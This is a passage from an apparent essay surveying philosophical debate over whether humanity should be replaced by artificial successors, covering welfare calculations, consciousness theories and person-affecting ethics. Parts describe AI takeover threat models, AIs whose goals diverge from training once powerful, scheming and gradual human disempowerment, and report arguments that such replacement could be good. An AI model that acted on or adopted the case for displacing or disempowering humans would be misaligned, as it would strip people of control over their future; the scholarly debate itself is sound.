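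Yet few people would take that gamble so easily. Replacement offers an 80 per cent chance of gaining 300 billion points per generation and a 20 per cent chance of losing 600 billion, so someone who gives losses more than twice the weight of gains should refuse. There is also a case for delay. Suppose that waiting one generation would settle whether the successors feel anything. Waiting loses 120 billion expected points, since humans hold the planet for another generation. Afterwards people would replace themselves only if the successors did feel, which raises the expected total from 720 billion to 840 billion in every generation and makes up for the delay after one. This assumes that people could find out, which may be the hardest part.

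The value of zero for unfeeling successors is also open to dispute. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes that digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences, and theories of welfare differ on how well such a mind could fare. Someone who thinks that getting what you want is good for you even if you feel nothing might give these successors 45 points instead of zero, which would raise the expected welfare of an artificial life to 81.

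A gap of 30 points may be too small. Caviola and Saad asked their respondents about digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare, which might have stronger moral claims to resources than we do. Some respondents doubted that the idea of such a capacity was meaningful. If it is, Shiller's argument becomes much stronger, but it would also require his happy successors to be replaced by anything that could use their resources better.

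### Imperfection, improvement and variety

Some people think that flaws and obstacles make human lives better. Shiller grants that a life in which we could get anything instantly might be happy but meaningless. However, he doubts that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. We do not consider ourselves lucky to be prone to cancer, and we do not teach our children to be bad with money so that they will value financial stability more. If some obstacles are good for us, designers could give them to our artificial successors too, such as a limited lifespan or a tendency to fail at love.

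That seems right about cancer, but less clearly so about love. If a designer had set the failure rate to make the story more satisfying, that would take something away from the eventual success. Shiller would say that evolution also sets our limits without our consent, and that few people think this spoils their marriages.

If human faults are the problem, we could try to fix them instead of replacing humans. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, because our bodies were not built for easy repair and our genes interact with our surroundings in complicated ways. Even perfected humans would need food and space. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short blog post, objects that humans have been making themselves artificial ever since they invented language and writing, and have lived better lives as a result. This is a fair reminder that humans can be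 improved without being replaced, but it does not answer the point about resources, because language and writing do not reduce how much food a person needs.

A third objection appeals to diversity. We protect gorillas and blue whales without asking whether something happier could use their habitat, so perhaps we should protect humans the same way. Shiller answers that designers could produce far more variety than exists among humans, who have similar bodies and goals. He also doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied. He suggests accommodating those who prefer natural variety by confining the successors to part of the Earth and returning the rest to nature. That proposal is hard to reconcile with his footnote about eradicating wild animals.

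He attributes the remaining resistance largely to attachment, which he compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. He cites *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), by the philosopher James Lenman, for the claim that it is not bad in itself if humanity ends sooner. Lenman does argue that it is hard to see why the date of extinction should matter from an impersonal, timeless point of view, but he adds that giving up that point of view lets us better appeal to our more local and particular concerns. On Lenman's account, caring about our own kind need not be a mistake, just as it is not a mistake for parents to care most about their own children. Racists also have attachments, so a defender of humanity has to explain why attachment to humanity is more like a parent's than a racist's.

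### Successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would create successors only if humanity were already doomed. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, meaning roughly that we matter for our own sake and not because we are useful, and that we should preserve our species. But they argue that leaving heirs would be better than leaving nothing if we faced a slow disaster that we could foresee but not stop, such as irreversible climate change or a run of incurable viruses.

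The heirs Lavazza and Vilaça imagine are humanoid robots that learn by imitation. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot companion to take her daughter's place if the girl dies. Each robot would pick up a particular person's voice, memories, tastes and affections. There probably wouldn't be enough robots for everybody, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world could settle this by voting, and suggest leaving it to a machine-learning algorithm that people might first agree democratically to trust. But people would still have to agree on what the algorithm should aim for, which is most of the problem it was meant to solve.

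This position denies Shiller's premise that dying out would be a small loss. Shiller counts only the effects on people alive at the time, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça think the end of humanity is itself a great loss. If this is the only premise that fails, and it fails for this reason, there may still be a case for creating successors to live alongside humans. There is also a case for creating them once humanity is doomed, because the great loss will happen anyway. In the worked example, if humanity is doomed, the human future is worth nothing instead of 600 billion points, so almost any successor would be an improvement.

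In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to a critic named Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça also concede that machine learning cannot guarantee successors much better than us, since everything about them would rest on human concepts. That casts doubt on Shiller's assumption that it would be easy to leave out our vices. If the successors turned out as quarrelsome as we are, their 90 points might fall to 65, which would weaken the reason to make way for them.

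The robots would probably not be conscious, at least in the way humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of the world's value would then be lost, but they think some would remain. The robots could behave morally and keep acquiring knowledge. They might even restart life from its chemical components and steer evolution towards conscious beings like us.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, first objects that this plan accepts extinction too quickly, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. That includes work on AI safety, because an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy the successors along with us. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might be able to stop the superintelligence. Erler replies that anyone who could build such a network would already have worked out how to make AI safe, and could use that knowledge to save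 humans.

Erler agrees, though, that it would be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, so he asks what the successors would be worth. On some theories of personal identity, a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and desires continue in the right way. If those states do not require consciousness, we might survive as machines that feel nothing. Erler finds this idea coherent but doubts such survival would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read.

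Erler thinks a worthy continuation of humanity would be a world of conscious AI systems that had inherited our better qualities. He thinks it would be better still if the same individuals lived on in a new form, as in the merger case, which he calls a "benign" extinction. This is consistent with Shiller's argument, which assumes that our successors are conscious. If Erler is right, the fallback plan also needs conscious machines, so preparing for extinction would mean learning how to build them.

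The sleepwalker example is persuasive that unconscious robots could not enjoy good lives of their own, but they could still be useful as gardeners. If there were a 5 per cent chance that they would bring back a population like ours, worth 600 billion points a generation, they would be worth an expected 30 billion, which is more than an empty planet. Lavazza and Vilaça argue along these lines in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), where they say the robots' value lies in preserving the human heritage and creating new life that could become conscious. They add that people can try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. That is true, but Erler's point was that the two efforts would compete for money and talent, and people might reasonably spend nearly all of both on staying alive.

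Torres cited Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal in a note objecting to "digital eugenics", part of an article on superintelligence and extinction. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, protested that he and Lavazza had advocated neither extinction nor replacement by superior descendants. He is right that they wrote about an emergency. But they say that humans matter because we are sentient, conscious and rational, and Shiller's creatures would be all three. To explain why such creatures should not replace us outside an emergency too, Lavazza and Vilaça would have to find some value in humans that the creatures could not share.

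## The view that it depends on what the successors are like

Shiller would make way only for creatures whose lives were significantly better than ours, and Erler wanted any successors to be conscious. Other writers think replacement is neither good nor bad in itself, and that whether to regret it depends on what the successors are like. They largely agree about which successors they would welcome, but disagree about which ones we would get.

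### Alexander's two futures

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes two possible futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the optimistic one, AIs are like science fiction robots. They live peacefully alongside humans for a while, then leave to settle the galaxy with some humans who have become cyborgs. Everyone else stays on Earth or dies out, perhaps because people prefer sexbots to real relationships. The robots have political squabbles, monuments to great robots of the past, and art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the pessimistic future, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, and nothing conscious remains.

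Alexander expects something in between, which he says he could regard as catastrophic or basically fine, depending on the details. His first criterion is consciousness, since losing it forever might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept successors that were distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of a chatbot at once, but a society of such copies might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Finally, he hopes the successors would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. The paperclip AI would study physics because it is useful for making paperclips, but it would have no such reason to make music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

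Individuality seems the hardest of these conditions to defend. If a hive mind felt as much joy as a whole nation, its joy would not obviously be worth less than the nation's, even though the hive mind would contain no friendships.

Alexander does not expect humans to avoid the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks any similar period when cyborgs outperform AI alone will end before the technology for merging exists.

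Alexander would still be uneasy even if the successors met every condition. He imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth, and bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He explains this by rights to life, liberty and property, not by loyalty to a species. He thinks aliens who would kill us for our planet are not as superior as they believe, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not use force. This explains why the invasion is wrong but doesn't settle whether peaceful replacement would be. If the aliens had bought the Earth at a fair price from people who wanted no children, his argument would give us no reason to object.

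### Hanson's comparison with our own descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants and that comparing them to aliens is a mistake. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. By this definition, he argues, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He says we are now giving AIs our habits of laughter, friendship, law and liberty so that they can live among us, and that they will pass these habits on to the AIs they build.

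Hanson compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed behind. Nobody lives in space yet, so both groups are descendants we might have, and there is no existing rival group to fear.

Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that our descendants would not share our values even without AI. Human cultures can vary enormously, and they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. If the pace of change increases more than fiftyfold over the next century or so, as he expects, people alive today may live alongside much more powerful humans whose values appal them. The older generation might hope to retire and live off its investments, but he says this is far from assured.

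He is right that nobody can promise the humans of the year 3000 will agree with us. Someone who fears AI only because its values might differ from ours has the same reason to fear their own human descendants. But his definition of genes is very broad. If a company bought a family's recipes and cooked from them, by that definition it would carry on some of the family's "genes", but the family would not consider it a child. Whether to welcome AIs as heirs depends on how much of what we care about they inherit, and we can't learn that by calling them descendants.

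Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a hostile outsider. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation as saying that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit murder and to create a worthless future, but that neither belief is true, so the extra fear is mere prejudice. Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear, as when a neighbour enjoys murder. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained for jobs in a human economy will have human values, and relies too much on laws to protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

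Carlsmith is more interested in the claim about future humans. Suppose their values would drift until their world seemed worthless to us, even after reflection. Hanson treats this as a reason to worry less about AI, but it could equally be a reason to worry more about future humans and try to influence their values too. One objection to influencing them is that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, and that even beings devoted to maximising suffering would be. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they had left us free to differ. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then rejecting it was an improvement by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change.

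This test is fairer to AI than asking whether it agrees with us now. A successor might reject much of what we believe and still pass, if we would agree with it once we understood its reasons.

### Christiano's good successors

In an essay quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Paul Christiano asks when we should be happy to give the universe to an AI that is not trying to do what we want. He would call such an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. Forced to guess, he thought unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the expected value we would lose by failing at alignment. He added that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

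Christiano thinks people confuse an AI that deserves kindness with one whose choices we should welcome. A conscious AI might suffer, which would be a reason not to mistreat it, but it might still want terrible things. He thinks people who trust AI picture it as being like children, when they could just as realistically picture it as being like corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the galaxy maximising profit, or something that once resembled profit. If it were better than humans at seeming human, anyone who doubted its worth would look like a moral monster.

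He does think some unaligned AIs would be good successors. As a deliberately far-fetched example, he imagines simulating the evolution of life on Earth until a civilisation appears, then giving it control of the real world. Its members would not be trying to do what we want, but they would have come about much as we did. By the golden rule, we might treat them as we would hope to be treated in their place. He would first test whether they would do the same for others, since otherwise generous civilisations would keep giving their planets to selfish ones.

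That example supports the case only for successors with a history very like ours, and companies do not make AI by rerunning evolution. Christiano would still much prefer aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

### Barnett's case for strange minds

Barnett, who has written on the economics of AI, is more optimistic. He finds no clear reason to expect unaligned AIs to produce less value than aligned ones under total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare. A person's desire for a luxury watch seems to him no worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip. If the AI is conscious, he counts its satisfaction at getting the paperclip as good.

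He also doubts that AIs would want anything as strange as paperclips. Since they learn largely from human writing, he expects their preferences to resemble ours without matching them. He doubts that aligned AI would produce a utilitarian paradise either, because few humans want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most would spend their new wealth on themselves and their families. They might also protect wilderness where data centres could have housed immense numbers of happy minds.

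In January 2025 Barnett applied similar reasoning to loss of power. Commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he suggested that a slow, peaceful decline in human influence could be good from an impartial point of view. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy as a class, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Nine months earlier, in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he had complained that "disempowerment" covers very different outcomes. He called one of them, in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live very well, "OK" and more or less what he expects by default.

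The comparison with the aristocracy shows that a group can lose power without a catastrophe. But an aristocrat's children could share in the new wealth by working as engineers or shopkeepers. If AIs outperformed humans at everything, humans could not do that, so they would depend on owning property and on AIs continuing to respect their property rights.

Barnett says human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive at the time would die. He considers it speciesist to give the survival of the species priority over the interests of individuals. He therefore has much less to say against the case in which humanity dies out without anyone's life being cut short.

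### The forecast that little of value would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect successors that nobody would welcome. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI developers do not choose a system's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce that behaviour.

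Evolution is their main example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but it gave us a liking for sugar and sex rather than a wish to spread our genes. When humans became clever enough, we invented artificial sweeteners and birth control. Similarly, an AI could behave well in training because its drives happen to fit that training, then find stranger ways to satisfy them once it had more power. The best way to satisfy those drives probably wouldn't involve humans, or minds enjoying themselves, because few ways of arranging a galaxy do.

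Yudkowsky has also argued that human values are fragile, so getting most of them right may not be enough, just as dialing nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly doesn't connect you to someone similar to your friend. In his example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

The phone number is a questionable comparison. Many of our values may be more like salt in a soup, which is worse without it but still much better than no soup. Leaving out boredom does seem to ruin the future, but leaving out the love of sport would not. Training on human writing, as Barnett points out, also makes a wildly random set of goals less likely. But *Foom & Doom 2* argues that learning from human text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that future AIs will be unlike today's language models. Barnett's argument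 weakens as AIs learn more from rewards and less from human writing.

Carlsmith thinks the fragility argument should also make us more uneasy about future humans. If tiny differences in values led to worthless worlds once somebody had enough power, we would have to fear a future shaped by our neighbours too. Most of us don't fear that, so either our neighbours' values are much closer to ours than an AI's could be, or values are less fragile than Yudkowsky believes.

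In a later talk about the book, Carlsmith also denied that doom follows logically from AIs having alien motivations. Plenty of people with odd tastes never try to seize power, and an AI with odd tastes might not either. This is an important reply to predictions of a violent takeover, but it is less comforting about peaceful replacement. If humans died out, the AIs would have the universe without needing to seize it, and could indulge whatever odd tastes they had.

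### What Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about

Their disagreement is mainly about facts. Neither man thinks a mind matters less because it runs on silicon, and Carlsmith notes that people like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs. Soares has written that he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future with their own sort of fun, even if he could hardly understand it, but he expects a desolate future with no fun in it. Barnett would lose most of his reason for optimism if he became convinced that the successors would feel nothing. Convincing Yudkowsky that they would lead rich and varied lives would remove much of his reason for despair, though he would still object to killing anyone to get there.

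Hanson's dispute with his critics is similar. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", he compared conflict with AI to conflict between overlapping generations. One reply was that humans may dislike their ancestors' values but rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate them. According to the reply, if Hanson thought AIs would differ from us no more than we differ from our ancestors, the dispute was factual and not philosophical.

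Some disagreement about values remains. A galaxy of conscious AIs could make paperclips forever and get deep satisfaction from each one. Barnett would count all that satisfaction as good, while Yudkowsky's reasoning about boredom implies that such a future would have lost nearly everything worth having. No discovery about AI training could settle which of them is right. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* suggests that Yudkowsky's attachment to preserving human values may have begun as a means to other things and become an end in itself. That would explain his attachment without showing that it is mistaken, since many things we rightly value for their own sake, such as friendship, probably began as means to something else.

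### Whether a computer could feel anything

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a digital mind could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. A program could in principle do either. According to integrated information theory, however, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs, so even a perfect simulation of a human brain would feel nothing. Other theories tie consciousness to being alive. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), by the neuroscientist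 Anil Seth, argues that consciousness may depend on how living bodies keep themselves going.

Barnett relies on theories of the first sort. He adds that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once and cannot be very rare. This comparison is some evidence that different brains can be conscious, but much weaker evidence that computers can be, because octopuses and humans are both animals with living nerve cells.

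Experiments have not settled the matter. A 2025 study in *Nature* tested global workspace theory and integrated information theory by recording the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories.

Some researchers therefore avoid relying on a single theory. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, propose taking a list of indicators from several theories and checking how many an AI system has. Shiller, whose case for replacement depends on conscious successors, and his colleagues combined several perspectives in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). They found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but that it was not decisive and was much weaker than the evidence against simpler programs.

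Dreksler, Caviola, Chalmers and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 70 per cent by 2100. Caviola and Saad's specialists were also fairly confident that digital minds are possible. But these estimates concern whether *any* AI will be conscious, and the AIs that replace us may not be. Barnett himself expects that whether the AIs in an economy are conscious will depend mostly on whether conscious ones do the work more efficiently. If unconscious AIs turn out to be cheaper, they could be the ones that replace us even if conscious AI exists.

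If the successors felt nothing, nearly everyone in this debate would count replacement as a disaster. The art and philosophy Alexander discusses would continue with nobody to enjoy them, and Barnett's paperclip-makers would get what they want without feeling any satisfaction. The main exception is preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by whether beings get what they want. Barnett notes that on this view it should hardly matter whether those beings are conscious.

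### Putting the conditions together

Suppose that a future run by humans is worth 100 points, that one run by conscious successors with decent values is worth the same, and that one run by successors who feel nothing is worth zero. Suppose also, for now, that a future run by conscious successors with alien values, such as the contented paperclip-makers, is worth 10. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the successors are conscious, and a 50 per cent chance that conscious successors have decent values, giving them the future has an expected value of 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10), or 38.5 points.

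Christiano's gamble offers a 90 per cent chance of the human future and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, so a good successor must be worth at least 90 points. Successors worth 38.5 points fall far short. To reach 90, they would need about a 95 per cent chance of being conscious and a 95 per cent chance of having decent values.

The table shows the effect of raising one of the two probabilities by 20 percentage points, under three opinions about successors with alien values. The last row is for the case where these successors suffer, for instance because a cruel kind of motivation makes them work harder.

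| Worth of conscious successors with alien values | Starting estimate | Consciousness at 90 per cent | Decent values at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (nearly as good as humans) | 66.5 | 85.5 | 67.9 |
| 10 (little value) | 38.5 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| −100 (widespread suffering) | 0 | 0 | 28 |

In the top row, which matches Barnett's view, consciousness matters a great deal and decent values hardly matter. In the middle row, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, the two matter about equally. In the bottom row, making consciousness more likely does not help, because it also makes suffering more likely. Moving from one row to another changes the starting estimate more than raising either probability does within the first two rows. Someone who was sure that integrated information theory was true could ignore these differences, because the chance of consciousness on ordinary computers, and therefore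 every figure in the table, would be close to zero.

The result depends even more on how much better than humans the best successors could do. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, guesses that a future nobody steers towards any moral goal would have less than a tenth of the value of one that AIs steered by a compromise between reasonable moral views. If the human future, valued at 100, is unsteered, successors with decent values would be worth more than 1,000. With the starting probabilities and a value of 10 for successors with alien values, the expected value rises from 38.5 to more than 353.5. The successors would then need only a 12 per cent chance of decent values to pass Christiano's test.

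That case for handing over quickly looks strong, but it rests on a guess about a civilisation nobody has seen, and a mistake would still be harder to undo than a delay. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog would also wait, and wants strong evidence that AIs are not scheming, that they reason well about ethics and will change their minds, and that they have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, before they are given most of the important decisions.

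## The claim that peaceful replacement harms no one

Many people who see nothing to regret in peaceful replacement argue that it makes things worse for nobody, because everyone alive gets to live out their life and people who never come into existence do not miss it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference extinction makes to people who will die anyway seems to be whether others survive them. Someone who thinks this difference matters has to explain why.

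### Who has to be worse off

The argument relies on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a version for actions, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. An impersonal view allows an outcome to be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Shiller's argument for replacement needs an impersonal view or something close to it, because he wants us to improve the future by changing who lives in it.

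Philosophers disagree about whom to count when judging whether replacement harms anyone. Presentists count only those who exist at the time of the choice. Necessitarians count only those who will exist whatever we choose, a group that could include a baby due next month. A wider view counts everyone who would exist in at least one of the outcomes, including humans who would be born only if humanity continued and digital minds that would exist only if it did not.

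People who hold the wider view still disagree about whether never existing can be a loss. Many of them accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that we have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. Jan Narveson, an early defender of this position, held that morality favours making existing people happier but is neutral about creating more happy people. If a couple have a child whose life is nothing but pain, that child suffers, but if they decide against having a happy child, nobody is deprived of anything.

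The table compares the dying-out case with a future in which humans keep having children and build no successors. It assumes, for now, that the people alive at the time do not mind dying out.

| Who counts | Who that includes | For whom dying out is worse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who exist at the time of the choice | Living humans | Nobody | Harmless |
| Those who will exist whatever we choose | Living humans and any children certain to be born | Nobody | Harmless |
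| Everyone in either outcome, with the asymmetry | Living humans, unborn humans and digital minds | Nobody if the digital minds live well; the digital minds themselves if they are miserable | Harmless only if the successors' lives are worth living |
| Everyone in either outcome, counting a good life as a benefit | Living humans, unborn humans and digital minds | Unborn humans, who miss out on good lives | A loss, which the digital minds' gain may outweigh |

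Presentists and necessitarians conclude that peaceful replacement harms no one partly because they don't count the digital minds. Suppose someone planned to create a civilisation of billions of tormented digital minds. None of those minds exists yet or is certain to exist, so on these views the plan would be worse for no one who counts. Few people who say that replacement harms no one would accept this. They can avoid it by adopting the asymmetry, but then they need to know how the digital minds' lives will go before they can call replacement harmless.

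David Heyd goes further than Narveson. In his book *Genethics* (1992), he argues that coming into existence is neither good nor bad for the one created, and that decisions about whom to create should depend only on the interests of people who already exist. Heyd's position is consistent, but it means that we would owe the duty not to create the tormented minds to living people, not to the minds themselves. We would owe those minds help only once they existed.

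### Why the quality of the successors drops out

Parfit's non-identity problem challenges even people who accept the asymmetry. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had waited a month, they would have had a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gregory Kavka with calling this the "precariousness" of existence. This is why a reckless policy may be worse for no one in Shiller's climate example.

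With digital minds, the problem arises even without such accidents, because designers choose whom to create. Suppose a company could fill the world with happy minds that have a welfare of 90 points, or save money by making duller ones with a welfare of 10. If it makes the dull minds, they cannot complain, because otherwise they would not exist, and the happy minds cannot complain because they never exist. So if replacing humanity with happy minds would harm no one, neither would replacing it with dull ones. Most people would still think the company had done something badly wrong by choosing the dull minds.

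The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to respond. One can accept the result, as Heyd does, and add that living people may still prefer happy heirs. One can say that the company acts wrongly although nobody is worse off, but this gives up the person-affecting view, so one can no longer use that view against Shiller's argument. One can say that making a mind with a built-in defect, such as constant frustration, harms that mind even though it could not have existed without the defect. Or one can say that the company acts wrongly because of its reasons and attitudes, such as contempt for whoever it creates.

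The last two responses suit someone who thinks replacement is harmless but wants to condemn careless builders, since neither implies a duty to create anyone. But a well-meaning company could make modestly happy minds without defects when it could as easily have made very happy ones. That still seems like a poor choice to make for the entire future, and neither response explains why.

Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, tries to explain it by counting a good life as a benefit to whoever gets it. Under his Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each of them more. In the earlier example, 20 billion successors at 40 points each had a higher total than 10 billion humans at 60, but each successor received less than a human. Parfit gives large benefits to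 individuals more weight than small gains spread over huge populations, so he could still prefer the humans. But 10 billion successors at 90 points would be better in both ways. His principle therefore lets us condemn the company's dull minds, but it also gives us a reason to replace ourselves with happy ones.

### What the living would lose

The table assumed that nobody alive would mind humanity dying out. How long people would have to live with it depends on how it happens. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, estimates that if everyone stopped having children at once, the last human would die within 110 to 120 years. If every couple instead had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to fall to one.

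When the slow decline begins, no one who will live through its later centuries has been born, so presentists give no weight at that point to how the last humans will feel. Necessitarians give almost none, because the decline affects which people will exist. Either could call the decline harmless without knowing whether it will be pleasant. Once the last humans exist, they count on every version of the view, but by then there may be little anyone can do for them.

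Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, describes what living people stand to lose, arguing that each generation has reasons of its own to care how soon humanity ends. People want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children to whom they can leave something they value. Lenman sees this desire as a central and admirable part of an ethical life, and he does not base it on any grand purpose for the species. He also thinks it can be outweighed. In his view, a couple who would have a child whatever its prospects have taken the desire too far, and so would a generation that created another one, knowing it would suffer badly, just to be remembered.

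Trisel thinks people exaggerate the loss. Ernest Partridge claimed that without posterity our lives would be "confined, empty, bleak, pointless". Trisel replies that they would be pointless only if all our goals concerned future people, and most do not. People graduate, marry, pursue careers and travel without needing anyone to come after them. He doubts that someone who delivers the mail or cares for hospital patients worries much about leaving a trace that lasts thousands of years. He compares insisting on leaving an everlasting trace to insisting on jumping to the moon.

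He is right about everlasting traces, but his list leaves out raising children, which many parents would give up last. A couple who choose not to have children may be content while their own parents grieve for the grandchildren they had hoped for. Samuel Scheffler thinks the harm would be much wider if no one had children, because so much of what we value depends on people coming after us.

Digital minds would soften some of these losses. Trisel says writers will struggle to influence readers in the distant future because people can read only so much, but a digital civilisation could read everything. It could also nurse the last humans and keep them company. This might satisfy the wish Lenman describes if people believed the digital minds cared about them. Someone who thought the minds felt nothing might find being remembered by them no better than being stored in an archive.

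### Four reasons extinction might be wrong

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns offers a way to decide which of these complaints matter morally. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and only reasons individuals have on their own behalf can support such a rejection. She considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong.

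Extinction would stop millions of people from being born. She does not count this as an objection, because someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject anything. She also excludes the loss of rational life and civilisation, because it is a loss to the world rather than a complaint that any individual can make. If humans died out, digital minds might keep much of civilisation going anyway.

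Her other two reasons are admissible. The first is that extinction could cause existing people pain or an early death, which they could obviously object to. In the dying-out case, however, nobody dies early and there need not be much pain. The second is that extinction could cause psychological trauma, and this reason applies even when nobody kills anyone. It also brings back some of what she had excluded, since a person who loves music may be distressed to think that no human will ever play it again.

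That distress still has to be weighed against other people's interests. Suppose a man is heartbroken that his generation is the last. His complaint would make dying out wrong only if he could reject a principle that lets people choose not to have children. But a woman who does not want a child has a much stronger objection to any principle that would require her to have one. So a contractualist can think that others should try to relieve the man's grief without concluding that anyone has acted wrongly.

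This reasoning depends on whether people are really free to choose. If a government made family life unaffordable to clear land for data centres, the heartbroken man could complain about the government instead of his neighbours, and couples who wanted children could complain even more strongly.

### What we owe to minds that do not exist yet

If unborn humans have no claim to exist, neither do digital minds that nobody has built, and we would wrong nobody by leaving them unbuilt, however wonderful their lives would have been. A person-affecting view that permits humanity to die out therefore gives us no duty to do so for the successors' sake. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds both that dying out harms no one and that we ought to make way for better minds. The first claim is easiest to defend if merely possible beings do not count, but then the second can be defended only by appeal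 to people who already exist.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption behind this view. They argue that nothing in Finneron-Burns's moral theory, or in that of the philosopher Johann Frick, rules out future people having a claim to be brought into existence, which they call an "existential" claim. Many people think they are lucky to have been born, and it would be odd to call them lucky if not being born could not have been a loss. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, human extinction may wrong an enormous number of people who would have had good lives.

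But this argument could also support replacement. If possible humans have claims to exist, it is hard to see why possible digital minds would not. If the same resources could support either 10 billion humans or 20 billion digital minds, twice as many claims would favour the digital minds. A defender of humanity would then have to show that the humans' claims were stronger, or find a reason to continue humanity that does not depend on claims to exist. Frick offers such a reason when he says that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

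If digital minds are moral patients, then once they exist, switching them off or making them miserable would be worse for someone. They may also need energy and land. On a strict presentist view, a child whom a couple might have next year has no claim to be born, but digital minds already running would have a claim to the electricity that the child would use. They could therefore be entitled to object to the birth of more humans. Existing humans could object on the same grounds to a company's plan to create another billion digital minds.

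This view gives priority to whoever exists first. A company that built digital minds quickly could change everyone else's obligations without persuading anyone that building them was a good idea, which seems a strange way to settle who inherits the Earth. A defender could reply that children change their parents' obligations in the same way, and nobody finds that strange. But parents bear most of the burden of their own children, whereas the company would create obligations for people who never agreed to them.

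Digital minds also make it less clear who exists. A human who has not yet been conceived is no particular person, but a company could store the complete design of a digital mind and never run it. A mind that has run and is now paused resembles a sleeping person, and deleting it looks like killing. A design that has never run is closer to an unused embryo. If a stored design counted as an existing person, a cheap hard drive could hold millions of people with claims against us.

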